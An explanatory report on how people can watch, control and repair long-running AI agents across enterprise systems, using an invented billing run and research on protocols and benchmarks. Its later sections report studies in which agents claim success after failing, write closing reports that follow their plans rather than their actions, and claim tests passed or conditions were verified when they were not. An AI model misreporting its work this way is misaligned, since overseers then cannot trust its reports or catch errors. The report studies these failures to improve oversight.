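# Supervising long-running AI agents across separate enterprise systems: visibility, control and recovery

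## Delegating long tasks to AI agents: the design problem

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools to reach a goal a person has set. An accounts clerk might ask one to correct a batch of overcharges, then turn to other work while the agent reads contracts, changes balances and writes to customers. Such a task can run for minutes or hours and involve several business systems that keep separate records. Designers of interfaces for this work mostly agree that the person who delegated it should be able to see what the agent is doing, interrupt or redirect it, and repair what it did.

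### Agents, tool calls, runs and traces

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. In *Beyond Generative* (2026), Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, writes that the rest of the system lets the agent break a goal into steps, carry them out, change course when a step fails and remember its earlier actions. A text generator usually completes one request and then resets. Yocco also distinguishes agents from robotic process automation, older office software that follows a fixed script (if X happens, do Y). An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it can handle contracts that are all worded differently, but nobody can list its steps in full beforehand.

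A language model by itself only produces text. To act, the agent makes a tool call, which is one request to another program, such as to read a record or send an email. The program returns a result, which goes back into the model's input, and the model produces the next call. Some calls only read data, but others write, meaning they change something outside the agent, and someone has to repair any mistaken write. A run is one delegated task from the instruction to the end, including every action and pause.

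A trace is the record of a run shown to a person: the plan, the steps, the tool calls, their results and the agent's stated reasons. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found traces beside the chat, next to the cursor, or attached to whatever the agent was working on. Users can follow traces live or read them afterwards. The stated reasons help only to the extent that they match what actually caused the agent's actions, and a trace can have too much detail to follow or too little to be informative.

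### How a run differs from a chat

In a chat, the person asks a question, reads the answer a few seconds later and decides what to do with it. A wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, and the person has a chance to notice a mistake at every turn. During a long agent run, the person loses most of those chances.

*Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) treats delegating long tasks to AI agents as a return to batch processing, the way people used computers before turn-taking. Turn-taking needs response times below about ten seconds. In batch processing, users handed a stack of punch cards to a data centre and collected a printout the next morning. Nielsen, a usability specialist who used such systems in the 1970s, remembers them as highly unpleasant. He thinks agents are harder to wait for in one respect, because a batch job followed explicit instructions and its outcome was often predictable,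 while an agent is given only a description of the desired outcome and has to work out how to achieve it.

Delegating to an agent also changes what a person has to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an earlier prediction system judged a single output, such as a risk score, while the user of an agent faces a stream of plans, tool choices and intermediate results. The system generates these faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Checking only the end product isn't enough, because some errors don't show there. The user also has to oversee the agent while trying to get their own work done.

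*Designing AI agents that know when to step back* (Amazon Science, 2026) describes the user's involvement as a curve that is high while they set goals and limits, drops during execution, and spikes again at review. Amazon's designers call the low stretches "valleys" and say they need deliberate provision for notification, approval, monitoring and auditing. It is less clear how much provision they need. In the designers' early tests of a prototype that adjusted its own prominence, some participants found the most communicative setting exhausting, while others appreciated the guidance.

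### An invented example: the billing run

The following case is invented, and its numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose a company has overcharged 40 customers and an employee asks an agent to correct the error. For each customer, the agent must read the contract, issue a credit, post a matching ledger entry and email a notice, each in a different system. That makes 160 actions, of which 40 are reads and 120 are writes.

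The agent processes the first 22 customers without trouble. From customer 23 on, the ledger rejects every entry, but the billing and email systems still work, so the agent keeps issuing credits and sending notices. The user stops the run after customer 30.

| Customers | Contract read | Credit issued | Ledger entry posted | Notice sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 23–30 | yes | yes | rejected | yes |
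| 31–40 | no | no | no | no |

By then the agent has attempted 120 of the 160 actions, and 112 have succeeded. A progress bar that counted attempts would stand at 75 per cent, without showing that eight customers have received credits and confirmation emails while the credits are missing from the company's books.

### The problem as designers state it

Benjamin Woodmansee led design and product management for a prototype in an enterprise AI incubation studio. His case study *Relay* (2026) starts from the premise that, as agents become able to act across tools and data, products will differ less in what the model can do than in what the user "can reliably understand, control, and recover from." He accepts that autonomy reduces manual effort, but says it can also add effort when users have to monitor background work they can't see, reconcile conflicting sources, or debug actions they didn't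 expect.

All three occur in the billing run. The employee cannot see the ledger while the agent works. After the stop, the billing system shows 30 corrected customers and the ledger shows 22. Somebody has to find out why the ledger started rejecting entries and why the agent continued anyway, which may be a separate fault.

Woodmansee's answer was a task view that users could inspect, joined to a workspace they could arrange from modules. It showed the state of the work, the points where a person could step in, and provenance, the record of which source, system and step each piece of information or change came from. He wanted people short of time to get this without extra set-up. His is one designer's account of a confidential prototype, with some details generalised or left out, and he gives no measurements of the three burdens. They are plausible, and the billing run shows how they could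 arise, but it would take experiments to establish whether they outweigh the effort an agent saves.

Others who build these products hold similar views. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Addy Osmani writes that anyone can build a working long-running agent in an evening from a short script and a file that stores its state. He says most of what Google and Anthropic have turned into products is the work of making that pattern "recoverable, secure, and observable at scale." Adobe Design's *Designing trust for agentic AI in enterprise software* draws on research for the company's marketing software. Users there accepted an agent acting on limited steps when little was at stake, but expected previews and the ability to override it as the financial or legal risk grew. The Adobe designers add that users lose trust when an agent does more on its own than they can see, even if its output is correct.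 In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) argue that human oversight has fallen behind what agents can do because interfaces are limited.

These people all build interfaces or the systems underneath them. Their agreement has some value as professional experience, but it's weaker evidence that the interface is the main bottleneck, since interfaces are what most of them offer.

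### Visibility, control and recovery

Woodmansee's premise contains three design goals, and the billing run gives each a concrete meaning.

- **Visibility** means that the supervising person can see the part of a run's true state that they need, when they need it: here, that the ledger has rejected customer 23's entry, before the agent issues the next credit.
- **Control** means that the person can pause, redirect, take over or stop a run in time to matter: here, halting it at customer 23, or telling the agent to go on reading contracts but issue no more credits.
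- **Recovery** means that, after an error or interruption, the person can bring the work back to an acceptable state: here, by posting the eight missing ledger entries, or by reversing eight credits and writing to eight customers again.

Visibility depends on observability, the degree to which anyone could work out the true state of a run from what the systems report. If the ledger logs each rejection but the employee, the only person who could stop the run, never opens the log, the failure is observable but not visible to them. If the ledger drops entries without reporting an error, the failure isn't observable, and improving the agent's screen won't make it visible.

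The goals also depend on each other. The employee's stop command worked at customer 30 and would presumably have worked at customer 23, but the employee saw no reason to use it in between. An interviewee in Microsoft's *Decoding agents* describes the aim as knowing enough about what is happening to trust that it's going well, and being able to step in when it isn't. The interviewee's examples of stepping in give finer control than a stop button. A user might ask the agent to alert them when it reaches the database step, or tell it to use a different database.

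### What long waits do to the user

Woodmansee's three burdens all come from the agent's side of the work. Nielsen adds one from the user's side, forgetting. He describes returning to a finished research task after a day of other work and struggling to recall what he had wanted from it. Forgetting can cause problems when the agent needs a decision after hours of independent work, and again at the end, when the user has to judge the result against an intention they no longer remember well. Old log entries also disappear and outside systems change, so a fault that would be easy to diagnose in a five-minute run may be very hard to trace in a thirty-hour one.

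Nielsen recommends that the agent ask its clarifying questions before the run starts, as OpenAI's Deep Research does before it spends half an hour on a report. The agent should then present what he calls a run contract, an editable card with a range for the finishing time, a cap on cost, a definition of "done" and a list of things the agent will not do. If the card takes longer than about a second to appear, Nielsen would let the agent start without waiting for a reply, because the user has probably looked away. The agent should still hold off on anything destructive and irreversible until the user approves.

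For the billing run, the definition of done would matter most. Suppose the contract defines a customer as done only when the credit, the ledger entry and the notice have all gone through, and requires the agent to halt at the first customer it can't finish. The run then stops at customer 23 with one unmatched credit to sort out, instead of eight credits and eight emails. But the employee, or the designer on their behalf, would have had to think of that rule.

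During the run, Nielsen wants short records of the agent's reasoning, which he calls conceptual breadcrumbs. A note that the first 50 papers contain three main arguments against the starting hypothesis helps the user judge whether the work is likely to produce something useful, while "Downloaded paper 245" shows only that the agent is busy. He also wants partial results, clearly labelled as incomplete, and checkpoints, which are saved states that let the agent resume after a failure at step 1,276 instead of starting over. When the user returns, a summary should restate the original request, the decisions so far, the current status and what will happen if they do nothing.

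Nielsen argues from long experience and his own use of these tools, and he doesn't report tests of the remedies. Many of his examples are also tasks that can be stopped partway without much harm. A user who stops work on a video or a literature review halfway loses time and money but may keep something useful, whereas a half-finished billing run has already changed customers' accounts. Nielsen notes that steps with side effects, such as sending an email or updating a database, may need a further action to offset them, because repeating the step could duplicate its effects. Such steps are likely to be the norm in business systems.

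### Five roles for the user

Developers can choose how much of a run happens without the user. This is the central claim of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and sort it into five levels according to the user's role.

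| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can do during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; leaves the long-term planning to the user | Direct everything; approve any action that the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and execution with the user | Edit the plan; take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and executes; asks for preferences and expertise | Pause, comment and request changes, perhaps without any direct takeover |
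| 4. Approver | Plans and executes; turns to the user only at obstacles it can't resolve or for consequential actions | Approve or refuse; supply credentials |
| 5. Observer | Plans, executes and works around obstacles alone | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to grade the risks of company-built agents. It traces the roles to an older scale, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment.

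The essay separates autonomy from capability by describing how one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, could handle the same research request at each level of autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The essay also distinguishes both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day.

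*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI systems grow more capable. This conflicts less with the essay's view than it seems to. The essay accepts that capability may influence autonomy, and capability does affect how much a developer can sensibly hand over, but the developer can still choose to hand over less. The company in the billing run could have used the same agent and still required a person's approval for every credit.

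Choosing a role is easier than making it work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that neither the essay nor the related literature systematically describes the technical means developers could use to move an agent up or down the scale. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such schemes leave out the mental work each role requires. When a request arrives, a competent approver has to follow the plan, remember what the agent has already done, consult scattered sources and foresee side effects.

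The billing run shows that the outcome can depend heavily on details that the user's role doesn't specify. At level 4, an agent consults its user when it hits an obstacle that prevents the work from continuing. The ledger's rejections didn't strictly do that, because the next credit and the next email still went through. An agent that interpreted "obstacle" this narrowly would continue past customer 23 without consulting its approver. At level 2, the employee would have the authority to step in at any time, but in the Knight Institute essay's example, the collaborator also shares a computer with the agent and can watch its findings accumulate in a common document. The employee in the billing run has no such document, only four systems that each contain part of the record.

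## Fragmented systems: why no single record shows the whole task

A run is fragmented when the facts a person needs to judge it sit in several systems and no single system holds them all. The billing run easily meets that definition. Fragmentation can mean several problems with different remedies, and a company can solve one without solving the others.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

When data is fragmented, systems hold conflicting or incomplete versions of the same fact. The contract store might show a price the company agreed in March while the billing system still charges the old one, which may be how the overcharge started. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company, built for training agents, that deliberately reproduces such faults. Its timestamps conflict, its records have gaps, and its servers cut long lists short without indicating that more records exist.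 Models that score well on tidier tests often fail there, for example by issuing wrong refunds or exposing customers' personal data. In the billing run, if a truncated list ended at the thirtieth customer, the agent could process everyone on it, see no error message, report success and leave ten customers overcharged.

When state is fragmented, each system records only its own step. The billing system has a credit for customer 23 but no field for whether the ledger accepted the matching entry. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for agents in enterprise software, formalizes this gap. When an agent takes action $a_t$ and the system moves to state $s_{t+1}$, the agent normally receives only the tool's response, $o_t^{\text{tool}} = \text{Resp}(a_t, s_{t+1})$, such as a success message or an error code. In a richer setting it receives the pair $(o_t^{\text{tool}}, \Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$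 is the audit record of what changed. "Credit issued" and "entry rejected" are both tool responses, and somebody still has to combine them to work out that the customer has a credit the company hasn't booked.

The agent's accounts on each system also differ in what they can read and change. The employee may be able to open the billing system but not the ledger's error log, while the agent has the opposite rights. Some of this separation is deliberate. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, now ties a client program's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so they don't work anywhere else. One powerful account for all four systems would make the record easier to assemble, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then control all four.

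Responsibility is also fragmented. The employee is responsible for the 40 customers, each system's administrator keeps that system working, and the security team looks for unusual account activity. They can all do their jobs well while eight credits are missing from the company's books.

Copying everything into one data warehouse overnight removes much of the conflict between versions. But the employee still can't see the ledger's rejections while the agent is working. The next morning, they may not have access to the warehouse, and checking it may not be their job.

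### The billing run at the moment of the stop

Suppose the ledger lists the entries it has accepted and puts rejections in a separate error log. When the employee stops the run after customer 30, the four main logs look like this:

| System | Successful actions | Customers | How the log looks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract store | 30 reads | 1–30 | Every request answered |
| Billing system | 30 credits | 1–30 | Every credit issued |
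| Ledger | 22 entries | 1–22 | Every entry complete and balanced |
| Email service | 30 notices | 1–30 | Every notice sent |

The ledger's administrator sees 22 good entries and has no reason to expect 30. Someone who compares the totals will notice the gap but might take it for a delay, since a ledger that posts entries in overnight batches would show the same gap at midday. Totals can also match even when individual records are wrong. For example, a run that credited customer 5 twice and skipped customer 6 would still show 30 credits.

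So the comparison has to go customer by customer. A customer is finished if all four actions went through, untouched if none did, and half finished otherwise. By this definition, 22 customers are finished, 8 are half finished and 10 are untouched.

The ten untouched customers don't appear in any of the four logs, only on the employee's original list. A joined record therefore has to include what the run was supposed to cover as well as what happened. "Finished" means only that four actions went through, so a customer who received the wrong amount would also count as finished.

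### Building a joined record

At the start of each run, the software that runs the agent creates a unique run identifier and attaches it, along with the customer number, to every tool call. The run identifier distinguishes the agent's credits from those that human clerks issued the same morning, and the customer number links the four actions for one customer. Ideally each system stores both with the record it creates. If the ledger discards them, someone has to match entries to credits by amount and time, which fails when two customers receive the same amount in the same minute.

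The software then records each event with a type from a fixed list, such as call sent, call succeeded, call rejected or run stopped. A program can count rejections by type, but can't reliably count free-text remarks like "posting didn't go through, moving on". It's worth logging a call both when it goes out and when the answer returns, because otherwise an unanswered call leaves no record.

Each event needs a timestamp with a time zone, preferably from both the agent and the receiving system. If two clocks differ by a minute, an email about a credit can seem to have been sent before the credit was issued.

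The event should also name the account the agent used. If it was the employee's account, someone reading the billing log can't tell the agent's credits from the employee's own. Model Context Protocol requires each request to carry a client identity, but its published example identifies the client by an application's name and version. A company that wants to know who delegated the work has to record that itself.

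Finally, the event needs provenance, which for a credit means the contract, its version and the clause from which the agent took the price. Without these, a reviewer can see how much customer 23 was credited but has to repeat the agent's work to check whether the amount was right.

With all of this in place, the record for customer 23 might look like this. The details are invented, and every row would also include the run identifier and customer number.

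| Time (UTC) | Event | Account | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Contract read: succeeded | Employee's, read-only | Line 23 of the employee's list |
| 10:14:05 | Credit: succeeded | Agent's own billing account | Contract, version 2, price clause |
| 10:14:07 | Ledger entry: rejected | Finance department's service account | Credit for customer 23 |
| 10:14:09 | Notice: sent | Employee's mailbox | Credit for customer 23 |

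The agent emailed the customer two seconds after the ledger had rejected the entry. No single system's log contains that sequence.

The last step is to translate each system's vocabulary into a shared set of task states, so that "posted" in the ledger and "applied" in the billing system both count as completed. This takes some judgement. An email service may report "accepted" for a message that bounces an hour later, so somebody has to decide whether "accepted" is enough to count the notice as completed.

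### What the current standards cover

Software developers don't have to invent all of this, because the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent hands work to another across different companies' software. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation dates version 1.0, the first stable specification, to March 2026. A2A would matter in the billing run if the ledger were accessed through a finance agent instead of an ordinary program.

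A task in the A2A protocol has its own identifier, a context identifier, a state, a history and the output it produced. The context identifier groups several tasks and messages, but it may not cover a whole run. According to A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, which describes the protocol before version 1.0, the receiving agent issues the context identifier with its first reply, so work that began separately with four agents would have four context identifiers.

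The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. Its current version, dated 2026-07-28, drops protocol-level sessions, so each request must be self-contained. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Model Context Protocol reports that this worked better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to the next. The handle also appears in the trace as an argument, which helps with record-keeping. But each server issues its own handles, so the company still has to add an identifier that all four systems share.

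The same version requires every request sent over the web to name the method and the tool in its headers. A gateway between the agent and its tools could therefore count 30 requests to the credit tool without reading their bodies, but it would have to read the replies to learn the result of each one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension called Tasks for work that outlasts a single request. Each task has an identifier, timestamps, a state and an optional message that can explain what went wrong. Tasks used to be an experimental part of the core protocol. An MCP proposal moved the feature out so that it could develop at its own pace, with the intention of bringing it back once it is stable and widely used.

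A2A and MCP have similar but not identical lists of states. The A2A column follows the definitions in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and the 1.0 changes that the Agentic AI Foundation lists.

| Situation | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Received, not yet started | Submitted | No separate state |
| Under way | Working | Working |
| Waiting for information | Input required | Input required |
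| Waiting for credentials | Auth required | No separate state |
| Finished successfully | Completed | Completed |
| Ended with an error | Failed | Failed |
| Stopped before the end | Canceled | Cancelled |
| Declined by the agent | Rejected | No separate state |
| Half finished | None | None |

The spelling of "cancelled" differs between protocols, so a program that compares the two words literally will miss the match. A2A also renamed its states in version 1.0, changing "submitted" to "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED", for example, so a company whose suppliers run different versions of A2A needs to translate between them.

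The last row matters more. If the billing run were a single task, it would end up as "cancelled", which is correct but doesn't help anyone who has to repair it. If the agent opened a separate task for each customer, the states would show 22 completed, 8 failed, and 10 cancelled or never opened, which is much more useful. But "failed" still wouldn't show that the customer already has a credit and an email. The repair depends on that information, so it would have to go into the task's message or history.

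A2A also treats the receiving agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent that hands over the work gets a description of the receiving agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the receiving agent's tools, memory or plan. Some suppliers will want that protection, but it means the customer's trace stops at the handover to the supplier's agent.

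OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs emit about their own operation, works at a lower level, recording each operation as a timed span. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. The billing run could appear as one workflow span with 120 tool spans below it, one for each attempted action. Because the conventions standardize the names used in spans, one dashboard could display data from different makers' agents.

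These conventions are unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.39 added names for MCP operations and version 1.41 added the workflow span. An earlier design recorded each message as a separate event, and Greptime says long conversations then produced large amounts of fine-grained data that people found painful to search. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The conventions still have the status "Development", so some names will probably change after a company adopts them.

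All three standards work only if the systems at the other end report something. Suppose the ledger is an old program that takes in entries and never replies. The agent's software can record that it sent an entry, but it can't confirm that the ledger posted it. OpenTelemetry doesn't help, because a program that emits no spans adds nothing to the record.

To catch a missing entry, the software can read the ledger after each write and check that the entry is there. This adds 40 reads to a full billing run and would find the missing entry at customer 23. Checking after every tenth customer needs only four reads, but in this case it would find the problem after customer 30, when the employee stopped the run anyway. If the software is not allowed to read the ledger, the joined record should show those entries as unknown. A2A has a state for this, "unspecified", and a cautious designer would use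 it even when it is tempting to count a call without an error as a success.

### Agents at work in simulated companies

Researchers who test agents on business software avoid the employee's problem by building all the systems themselves. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulated company into one container, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. It spans eight domains, including customer service, human resources, email and a hybrid category that combines several. Specialists wrote 1,150 tasks, solved each one by hand and wrote database queries to check the final state. An agent passes a task only if every check succeeds, and tasks average 5.3 checks. The graders can run these checks because they have a complete joined record, which most companies don't have.

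Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 14 models, completed 37.4 per cent of the tasks. Strict company rules seem to cause at least as much trouble as the number of systems. The model scored 51.9 per cent in email and only 30.7 per cent in the hybrid category, where tasks cross between systems, but it also scored low in human resources (32.1 per cent) and IT service management (23.8 per cent), where tasks stay within one domain. The models did worst on the checks for permissions and procedure.

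Success also fell as tasks got longer. The commercial models averaged about 35 per cent on tasks that took a human expert 4 steps and under 20 per cent on those that took 16. It isn't clear how this applies to the billing run, which has 160 actions but repeats the same four for each customer.

Several of the typical failures would leave a run half finished. Agents created records without looking up what those records had to refer to, omitted follow-up changes that company policy required, and declared the work complete too early. The benchmark also contains 30 impossible tasks, which an agent should decline without changing anything, but the best model did so only 53.9 per cent of the time. The billing run becomes something like an impossible task at customer 23, and is harder to handle because it was possible until then.

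Malay and colleagues argue that planning is the main bottleneck. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Three weaker models scored 14 to 35 percentage points higher when given a plan written by a human expert, roughly double the gain from plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a human plan, Sonnet's own score on customer service tasks rose from 16.7 to 55.7 per cent.

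Those are large effects, but the experts had built and solved the tasks, so their plans already contained the right order of steps and the rules that applied. Some of the gain probably comes from knowing how the systems behave. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *StarHarness*. They kept the model fixed and let a program revise the software around it, including prompts and tool interfaces. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.3 to 43.7 per cent on the benchmark's 103 IT service tasks, and by 15.1 points on the tasks the program hadn't used in its search. Some revisions were simple repairs, such as removing empty values that the server would reject. Others added rules that the tool descriptions left out, for example that an incident's priority has to change together with its impact and urgency.

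Newer models do better, though by less than one might expect. ServiceNow, which created the benchmark, listed GPT-5.4 at 34.8 per cent on its own leaderboard, still behind Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) ran the tasks independently with different agent software, so its scores aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 led there in July with 51 per cent, and was still first, at 51.1 per cent, on the later leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which includes models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores alone don't show whether the top result has stayed near one half because of what agents can't yet do or because some tasks are ambiguous or have faulty checks.

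Claude Fable 5 also passed 79 per cent of the individual checks, compared with 51 per cent of whole tasks. If failures were independent and every task had 5.3 checks, it would complete only about 0.79^5.3, or 29 per cent, of tasks. It completed more than that, so its failures probably cluster in certain tasks. A supervisor who spot-checks single actions will form a much better opinion of the agent than one who checks whole tasks.

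The agent's own closing report isn't a reliable record of the whole task either. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a study for the automation company Zapier, tested agents on tasks across 47 simulated business applications. When the agents failed, they usually reported success anyway, in 72 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 91 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Given lists of emails or sales leads, they often handled only some items but reported that they had done them all. This error is a particular concern when a task covers 40 customers.

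The top score was 9.9 per cent in April 2026, but Shepard and Salimans had based the tasks on workflows that Zapier's customers had struggled to automate, and then made the easy ones harder. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97 per cent. A well-specified billing run may be closer to these simple tasks, at least while the ledger accepts its entries.

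### Who watches which part

The protocols define messages and states but don't assign anyone to look at them, so before the run starts, a company has to decide who will.

For the billing run, the employee is best placed to watch the joined record, because only the employee has the list of 40 customers and knows what a finished correction looks like. The ledger's administrator needs only the rejected entries, the reason for each, and the run identifier, which shows that the eight unusual rejections belong to the same task. The security team needs to see the account behind each action and get an alert if the agent touches a system outside the task, but it doesn't need contract details such as customer 23's price clause.

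This division can keep existing permissions in place. From the message "customer 23, ledger entry rejected, 10:14:07", the employee knows enough to stop the run without seeing company accounts they aren't entitled to read.

Somebody also has to maintain the joined record, a job that is easy to overlook because it isn't part of running any of the four systems. If the connection to the ledger's error log breaks, the record will show no rejections, just as it would if the ledger had rejected nothing. The maintainer has to make "no rejections" look different from "no data from the ledger", and check after each software update that all four systems are still sending data.

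When the work is divided, each person may assume that someone else is handling the problem. An administrator who receives eight rejected entries may treat them as a routine formatting fault to fix later, unaware that an agent is still crediting accounts and emailing customers. The first rejection has to reach both the administrator and the employee, because the employee can stop the run but needs the administrator to repair the ledger, and the administrator may have no authority over the run.

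## Visibility: what to show, and whether people then find the errors

A joined record of the billing run would contain the ledger's rejection of customer 23's entry. The employee would still have to notice the rejection, understand that the customer now has a credit the company hasn't booked, and realise that the agent is about to do the same for customer 24. Researchers have recently begun testing displays meant to help with this kind of checking. In their experiments, better displays made the work faster or less tiring, but did much less to help people catch more errors.

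### Why a log or an explanation isn't enough

Logging an agent's actions doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. An average run had about 12 steps, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling and abandoned searches. Sorting all 1,177 steps took about 20 hours, or roughly a minute per step. At that rate, the billing agent's 120 attempted actions would take about two hours to read. The billing steps are more uniform, so the employee would probably read them faster, but not fast enough to stop the run at customer 23.

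A failure can go unnoticed even when the log contains evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs, found that in 72 per cent of failures the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. This finding is about agents rather than people, but a human supervisor would have had to find the same evidence in the same record.

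Current agents usually write their own explanations, meaning accounts of what happened and why. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such accounts with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Half of the sessions had 59 or more actions, while the typical closing report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log.

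The more worrying result concerns agents that departed from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report $R$ appeared, in the same order, in the plan $P$ and in the log $L$:

$$C(R,X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

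LCS is the length of the longest sequence the two records share, allowing gaps. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. The median score was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally lean towards the plan. But the score rose as the agent's actions diverged from its plan (correlation 0.55). Agents that kept to their plans mostly reported what they had done, while those that abandoned their plans tended to write reports closer to the plan.

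In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and had not run any tests. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is reasonable only if the tests ran.

The study covered only coding sessions, 83 per cent of them from one product, Claude Code, and its score is coarse because each report has only about four claims. A report can also lean towards the plan and still be right about the outcome. In the billing run, though, the plan has four actions for each of 40 customers, and a report based on it would wrongly describe customer 23 as corrected.

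An agent can get the right result and still give a false account of how it got there. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title but claimed to have independently verified every condition in the question, though its trace didn't support that claim. Someone who checked only the essay title would have no reason to doubt the claim, and might then trust a similar one in the next report.

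### What a supervisor needs to see

Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate aircraft, power plants and similar equipment, call a person's grasp of a changing situation "situation awareness". In the standard account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* explains her three levels. Perception means detecting the relevant facts, as when a pilot reads the altitude and heading. Comprehension means combining those facts to understand what is going on. Projection means predicting how things will develop if nobody acts. Each level depends on the ones below it.

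In the billing run, perception is seeing that the ledger has rejected an entry. Comprehension is understanding that the customer has a credit that the company's books don't show, and projection is expecting the same to happen to the next customer within seconds. A red error code helps the employee only with perception. Adding more information can also make things worse, because attention is limited and the employee may spend the time reading about successful credits.

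*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the three levels to AI agents and argues that perception becomes more like diagnosis, because the person has to look for signs of where a whole run is heading instead of judging separate outputs. A single rejection might come from a typo in one customer's record, but three in a row for the same reason suggest a problem with the ledger. A display that shows only the latest event would hide this pattern.

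The table below lists what the employee would need at the stop after customer 30. The right-hand column is invented, like the rest of the example.

| What to show | Mainly supports | In the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and requirements | Comprehension | 40 customers, each needing a credit, a ledger entry and a notice |
| Current state | Perception | 22 finished, 8 half finished, 10 untouched |
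| Changes made | Perception | 30 credits, 22 ledger entries, 30 emails |
| Assumptions | Comprehension | The latest version of each contract sets the right price |
| What the agent looked for and didn't find | Comprehension | Ledger confirmation for customers 23–30 |
| What comes next | Projection | A credit for customer 31 |

Designers often leave out the agent's assumptions and the missing information, perhaps because an ordinary log has no obvious place for them. A log may record that the agent read version 2 of a contract, but not that it assumed version 2 was in force or that it could have used another version.

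Different errors also need different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* labels 44 runs as incorrect verification, meaning that a checker wrongly approved the work. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and the rest with a corrupted handover, a misread result or a faulty brief. Depending on the run, the checker would have needed the source of a claimed fact, the actual state of a system or the user's original request to catch the error. A display that shows only one of these will help with only some of the failures.

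Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. If the billing agent reported after every ten customers, its third report would be a table of customers 21 to 30 with eight gaps in the ledger column. The gaps would be hard to miss, but the agent would already have sent all eight emails.

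### Yocco's method for choosing what to show

Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* describes two ways designers avoid deciding what to show users. A "black box" hides everything behind a message like "Working". A "data dump" streams every log line and tool call. Users learn to ignore the stream, and when something breaks, they lack the context to fix it.

Yocco's alternative starts with a Decision Node Audit. Designers, engineers and someone who knows the subject map every step the agent takes, from the user's request to the result. They mark the steps where the agent has no exact match and must make a best guess, such as deciding whether a contract clause that is 90 per cent similar to the company's standard is close enough. An engineer explains what the system compares at each marked step, and a writer turns the explanation into a message. For a contract-reviewing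 agent that Yocco worked on, "Reviewing contracts" became a notice that the liability clause differed from the standard template and that the agent was analysing the risk.

An audit usually finds more of these points than a user could follow, so the team sorts them by impact and risk. Yocco describes an insurer, under the invented name Meridian, whose agent logged more than 50 events for each accident claim. The team hid a routine server check but showed the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's market value, because it affected the payout. Customers who had seen only "Calculating Claim Status" now saw the agent assess their photos, review the police report and check their policy. The wait was just as long, but Yocco reports that users' confidence recovered.

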